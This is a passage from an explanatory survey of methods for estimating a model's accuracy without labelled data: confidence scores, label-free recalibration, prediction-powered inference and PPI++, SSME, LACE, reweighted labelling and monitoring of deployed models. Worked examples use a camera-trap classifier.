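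The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and it did not match the key. For six of these questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without labels, because both models accept a claim and its opposite. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and these contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false.

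### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is costs much less than drawing many samples, but the answers can be nearly useless. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, compared three scores on 1,500 short factual questions, using a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

- The probability of being right that the model stated had an AUROC of 0.559.
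- The probability it gave to the word "true" when asked whether its answer was true had an AUROC of 0.596.
- The share of 16 samples that gave the same answer had an AUROC of 0.825.

The first two scores were near 100% for almost every answer, right or wrong, so averaging them would give an accuracy estimate near 100% regardless of the true accuracy.

On 31% of two-step questions, the sample-based score was higher for the whole question than for the second step alone, even when the researchers supplied the answer to the first step. This should not happen if the scores are coherent probabilities, because anyone who can answer the whole question can also answer its second step.

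Another score is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words in its answer. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this score on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.681 on MMLU-Pro and 0.782 on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The score ranks answers well enough to help decide which questions to pass to a stronger model, but a ranking alone does not give an accuracy estimate.

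### Recalibration without labels

Temperature scaling needs labels, but a second model can sometimes take their place. Training a language model to follow instructions often makes it more accurate but also more overconfident. The original version, called the base model, tends to be better calibrated, so *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to correct the later version's confidence.

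The method looks for contradictions between the two models' probabilities. In one example, a strong model predicts the chance that an investment will double, giving 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, an average of 40%. A weaker model, known to be calibrated, always predicts 50%, so the strong model's average must be 10 points too low. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, raising the two predictions to 20% and 80%. If the true average is 50%, this lowers the mean squared error by 0.01, however the successes are divided between the two halves.

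In tests on three families of 8-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the method cut calibration error by more than 40% on common benchmarks and largely preserved the stronger models' accuracy.

The method is not guaranteed to help when the two models do not contradict each other. Suppose the strong model instead predicted 10% and 90%, while the true rates were 40% and 60%. It would be badly overconfident, but the method would change nothing because the strong model's average of 50% would match the weaker model's.

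The method can also do harm if the reference model is wrong. If the investments in the first example doubled in 10% and 70% of cases, the strong model was already right, and moving its predictions to 20% and 80% makes them worse. Kong and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for a reference that is only approximately calibrated, but the guaranteed benefit disappears if the calibration error is too large. They suggest checking the reference on a small labelled set. Without labels, a user has to assume that the base model stays calibrated on the new questions.

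### Models trained to predict correctness

A developer with labelled examples can train a separate model to predict whether an answer is right. Counting the predicted errors gives an accuracy estimate, as counting flagged photos does for the self-training ensemble. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) uses this count to rank datasets by how accurate a model is on them. The ranking can be correct even if the estimates are wrong, because the order would stay the same if every estimate were 20 points too high.

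Such predictors can fail on new kinds of question. Nguyen trained one on 1,000 labelled examples to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Its AUROC averaged 0.662 on other MMLU-Pro questions but only 0.546 on TriviaQA, barely better than chance. The log-probability score, which needed no labelled examples, did better on both. Nguyen argues that the predictor had learned which MMLU-Pro topics were difficult, which did not help it on trivia.

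Using a model's internal activity does not remove the problem. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the activity of two models to find false claims among those both had accepted. On the kinds of claim it was trained on, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a simpler score based on the probes' confidence. On new datasets, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66. Activity from one model worked as well as activity from both, which suggests that the detector was detecting doubtful claims in general rather than a sign specific to errors the two models share.

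## How many labels is an unlabelled estimate worth, and how should it be used?

An unlabelled estimate can be worth anything from a couple of labels to several hundred. For a model that is 80% accurate, an unlabelled estimate with an average error of 6.7 points is as accurate as one based on about 23 randomly chosen labels, and an average error of 2 points is equivalent to about 250 labels. If people can label new data on demand, the unlabelled estimate is most useful for getting a more accurate result from a small labelled sample and for deciding when to collect one.

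### Converting estimation error into labels

Suppose someone labels n randomly chosen target photos and uses the share that f gets right as the accuracy estimate. If the true accuracy is p, this share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is about 0.80 standard deviations, so

mean absolute error ≈ 0.80 × √(p(1 − p) / n), which gives n ≈ 0.64 × p(1 − p) / (mean absolute error)².

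Average thresholded confidence (ATC) had a mean error of 6.7 points in Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.067² = 23 labels. The next table applies the formula to other cases. These label counts are new calculations, not published results.

| Average error of the estimate | Labels, if f is 50% accurate | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
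| 10 points | 16 | 10 | 3 |
| 6.7 points | 35 | 23 | 7 |
| 5 points | 64 | 41 | 12 |
| 2 points | 400 | 250 | 76 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 1,000 | 300 |

The self-training ensemble with random initialisation gave an accuracy estimate that was off by 1.5 points on camera traps. For a model with 40% accuracy, that is about as close as an estimate from 680 labels. In the independent re-run, the version with representation matching was off by 28.1 points from MNIST to SVHN, which is about as close as an estimate from two labels.

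Even when a labelled sample and an unlabelled estimate have the same average error, the labelled sample is better evidence. It is unbiased, while unlabelled estimates tend to be too high. It also has a valid confidence interval, roughly ±16 points for 23 labels and ±5 points for 250, although with only 23 labels an exact binomial interval is safer than the usual formula. An unlabelled estimate can be judged only by its accuracy on other shifts, and its error may be larger on the new one.

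### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines predictions for all the data with labels for a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientific measurements in general. For averages, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. To estimate accuracy with it:

1. Predict for every target photo whether f is right. An error detector can supply this prediction, g, which is 0 for flagged photos and 1 for the rest.
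2. Average g over all target photos. This is the unlabelled estimate.
3. Label n photos chosen at random, and set y to 1 where f is right and 0 where it is wrong.
4. Average y − g over the labelled photos, and add the result to the unlabelled estimate.

Detector C from the first section never raised a false alarm but missed a third of f's errors. If it flags 2,000 of 10,000 new photos, the unlabelled estimate is 80%, although the true accuracy is 70%. An ecologist then labels 100 randomly chosen photos from the 10,000 and finds that f is wrong on 27. The detector flagged 18 of those errors and missed nine, so the average of y − g is −9/100. The corrected estimate is 80 − 9 = 71%.

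The labels alone would give an estimate of 73%, with a 95% interval of ±8.7 points. The corrected estimate has a narrower interval, ±5.6 points, because y − g varies less from photo to photo than y does.

The correction removes the detector's bias, however large, but only if the predictions do not depend on the labels used to correct them. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition. An ecologist using a self-training ensemble should therefore run it on all the photos before drawing the ones to label. Adding the new labels to the ensemble's training data would make its predictions look better on the labelled photos than on the rest.

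### When do the predictions save labels?

Plain PPI saves labels only if y − g has a lower variance than y. For each of the three imaginary detectors, the table shows how many labels would be needed without PPI to match the precision of 100 labels with it. All three cases assume a true accuracy of 70% and many more unlabelled photos than labelled ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
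| Unlabelled estimate | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between g and y | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Worth of 100 labels with plain PPI | 175 | 58 | 233 |
| Worth of 100 labels with the best weight on g | 204 | 102 | 240 |

PPI corrects the bias in a detector's unlabelled estimate, so how much the detector helps depends on how well it separates f's right answers from its wrong ones. Detector B's estimate is exactly right, but plain PPI using B and 100 labels is only as precise as 58 labels alone. Detector C's estimate is 10 points too high, but C saves the most labels.

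*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that limits the damage from poor predictions:

estimate = average of y over labelled photos + λ × (average of g over all photos − average of g over labelled photos).

A λ of 0 ignores the predictions, and a λ of 1 gives plain PPI. When unlabelled data is plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of y and g divided by the variance of g. Each label is then worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between y and g. This value is never less than one, so the method seems to carry no risk.

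In practice, however, λ must be estimated from the same few labels, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ beats using the n labels alone only if the correlation is greater than 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. By this rule of thumb, Detector B would need more than 51 labels to help, and even then the gain would be tiny.

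Using the same labels to choose λ and calculate the interval also makes the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth. With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. *Cross-fitting* corrects this by choosing λ on one half of the labels, applying it to the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results. It restored the coverage, but the method then needed about 20 labels before it improved on the labels alone. Cross-fitting also raises the minimum correlation for bell-shaped data, to 0.35 with 20 labels.

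In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied language models that judge other models' answers. They proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

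This limit matters for camera traps, where the self-training ensemble was often less accurate than f. On target 9, the ensemble's estimate was within 3.8 points of f's true accuracy, about as good as an estimate from 100 random labels. But the published error-detection figures imply a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.42 between the ensemble's flags and f's errors. Using those flags in PPI++ would make 100 labels only as useful as about 114 to 121. Missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in the accuracy estimate, but PPI gains nothing from this.

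Predictions may also be informative for only some inputs. An ensemble might detect f's errors well in daylight photos but badly in night photos. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows that useful and misleading predictions can cancel out, so that there is no correlation overall and PPI++ gains nothing. Xu and Sun's method estimates where the predictions are informative and uses them only there. The estimate stays unbiased if the same filter applies to labelled and unlabelled inputs.

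### Evaluating several classifiers at once

An older approach uses the labels to recalibrate a classifier's scores, then averages those scores over the unlabelled data. *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance* (Gronsbell and Cai, 2017) applied this to algorithms that identify patients with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis from medical records.

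Developers now often have several classifiers for the same task. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use all their scores together in a method called *semi-supervised model evaluation* (SSME). If three classifiers score each patient's risk, each patient is a point in three-dimensional space, and patients with the same true label tend to lie near one another. The method alternates between two steps:

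1. Estimate how likely each unlabelled patient is to belong to each class, given where that class's scores tend to fall.
2. Re-estimate where each class's scores fall, weighting the patients by those probabilities.

The labelled patients keep their true labels throughout. At the end, SSME draws labels for the other patients from the estimated probabilities, scores every classifier against those labels, and averages over many draws.

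Shanmugam and colleagues tested SSME with 1,000 unlabelled examples on three hospital outcomes, toxic comments and a molecular property. The table shows the mean absolute errors for accuracy from the first version of their paper, in percentage points, averaged over these five tasks. AutoEval is a form of PPI.

| Labels | Labels alone | AutoEval | SSME, one classifier at a time | SSME, all classifiers |
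|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

With 20 labels, SSME did as well as roughly 300 labels would alone. AutoEval barely improved on the labels.

But SSME's average error hardly changed between 20 and 100 labels, which suggests that some of it comes from how SSME models the scores rather than from too few labels. For the molecular property, SSME's error was 2.3 points with 20 labels and 2.4 with 100. Using the 100 labels alone gave a smaller error of 2.0 points. PPI is less accurate with few labels, but its error keeps shrinking as labels are added.

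SSME also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. An ecologist could meet this condition by labelling a random sample of the new photos, but not by reusing labelled photos from the old cameras.

### Accuracy for subgroups

A single accuracy figure can hide poor performance on one group, and a small random sample may contain few or no members of that group. SSME can estimate accuracy within one group using what it learned from everyone's scores. With 20 labels in total, it reduced the error of performance estimates for a hospital model by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labels alone.

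*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents LACE, a method for estimating a language model's accuracy on each kind of question. It uses signals that are easy to collect for every question, such as another model's verdict or the model's stated confidence. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the labelled geometry questions. A second model, acting as judge, gives its answers an average score of 0.65 on those questions and 0.70 on all the geometry questions, so the labelled ones were probably harder. If accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in judge score, LACE raises the estimate by 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, to 64%.

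The judge can be biased, because only the difference between its two averages matters. LACE learns the 0.8 separately for each group, and if the signals are uninformative there, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. In theory, each label is worth

1 / (1 − (1 − π) × R²)

ordinary labels, where π is the fraction of questions with labels and R² is the share of the variation in correctness that the signals explain within the group. If 10% of questions have labels and R² is 0.5, each label is worth 1.8. In tests on eight benchmarks, the measured gains ranged from 2.73 to 11.03. Gains this large do not contradict Dorner and colleagues' limit, which concerns a single judge no more accurate than the model.

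### Labelling the flagged inputs

Someone who wants to correct or retrain f should label mostly flagged photos, because f makes more errors on them. But f's accuracy on those photos is lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose Detector A flags 3,000 of 10,000 photos, and f is right on 20% of the flagged photos and 91% of the others. An ecologist labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged photos and finds that f is right on 10 of the flagged photos and 46 of the unflagged ones. f's accuracy on these 100 photos is 56%, but its accuracy on all 10,000 is about 70%.

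The remedy is to divide each labelled photo's contribution by its probability of selection. Zhang and colleagues call this by its usual name, Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Each flagged photo had a 50/3,000 chance of selection, so each labelled one represents 60 photos, while each labelled unflagged photo represents 140. The estimated number of correct answers is 10 × 60 + 46 × 140 = 7,040, or 70.4%.

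The next table shows what to expect from different ways of spending 100 labels.

| Labels spent | Errors found | Accuracy without reweighting | 95% margin after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 30 | 70% | ±9.0 points |
| 50 flagged, 50 unflagged | 44 | 56% | ±6.4 points |
| 90 flagged, 10 unflagged | 73 | 27% | ±12.4 points |
| 100 flagged | 80 | 20% | no valid estimate |

Splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged photos finds more errors than random sampling and also gives a more precise accuracy estimate. Moving almost all the labels to flagged photos finds still more errors, but the estimate then depends on ten unflagged photos that each represent 700. If the ecologist labels only flagged photos, reweighting cannot correct the estimate, because the sample includes none of the errors the detector missed.

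The SSME experiments included *active testing*, which also chooses which examples to label. Its average error on the five tasks was 6.1 points with 20 labels and 6.2 with 100. An unbiased estimate should have improved with five times as many labels, so the weighting probably did not remove all the bias.

### Monitoring a deployed model

Engineers who run deployed models usually track changes in the inputs and in data quality, but Leest and colleagues note that these correlate only weakly with lost performance. An accuracy estimate indicates performance more directly, but it can be misleading if it is based on a wrong assumption about what caused the change.

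Leest and colleagues showed this with their music-streaming model. They estimated its F1 score after customers became less active, after a fault set half of the activity records to zero, and after both. Importance weighting was off by 0.01 when only behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when only the data were faulty. When both happened, it was off by 0.11, while assuming that the score had not changed was off by 0.06.

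The researchers recreate the fault on old, labelled data. If 60% of current records lack the customer's age, they delete the age from 60% of old records and fill the gaps as the live system does. They then weight the old records to match the current mix of customers, using only features that the fault did not affect, and score the model against the labels. When records were missing data, the method's estimates of the streaming model's accuracy were off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change. The method needs logs that record which faults occurred, and the researchers introduced the faults in these tests themselves.

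They also simulated twelve weeks of monitoring, with labels arriving after 37 days. The estimates were better on average than those from importance weighting, but they missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Nobody could have bought labels to check the estimates that week, because the customers had not yet decided whether to renew.

A team can use labels that arrive late to test the estimator. It runs the estimator on past periods or sites, using only the data available at the time, and compares each estimate with the accuracy measured later from the labels. Suppose a park has done this for 19 earlier camera sites, and the largest overestimate was 8 points. If a new site is no different in kind from the earlier ones, the chance that its overestimate will be larger than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. A park that needs at least 70% accuracy could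 therefore label a random sample whenever the estimate falls below 78%.

A higher alarm level catches more failures but uses more labels on models that are working well. The 1-in-20 figure doesn't apply if the new site differs from all the earlier ones, for example by having new species. If labels can't be collected quickly, the team can respond to an alarm by switching to a simpler fallback model or warning the people who use the predictions.

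The park should also label some random photos when there is no alarm, because the estimator can miss a failure completely, as it did in week 8. At 80% accuracy, 100 labels give a margin of error of about ±8 points, which is enough to reveal a 20-point fall.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run independently every month, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) presents a test that avoids this problem. Each batch of labels and predictions produces a number that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The test multiplies these numbers and raises an alarm if the product reaches 20. If nothing has changed, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however many times the team checks.

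The guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor, but it requires accurate knowledge of what the data look like when nothing has changed. A team using an error detector's flags must also assume that the detector still flags the same share of f's errors and the same share of f's correct answers if it wants to conclude from an alarm that f's error rate has risen. A new camera could change both shares without making f less accurate.
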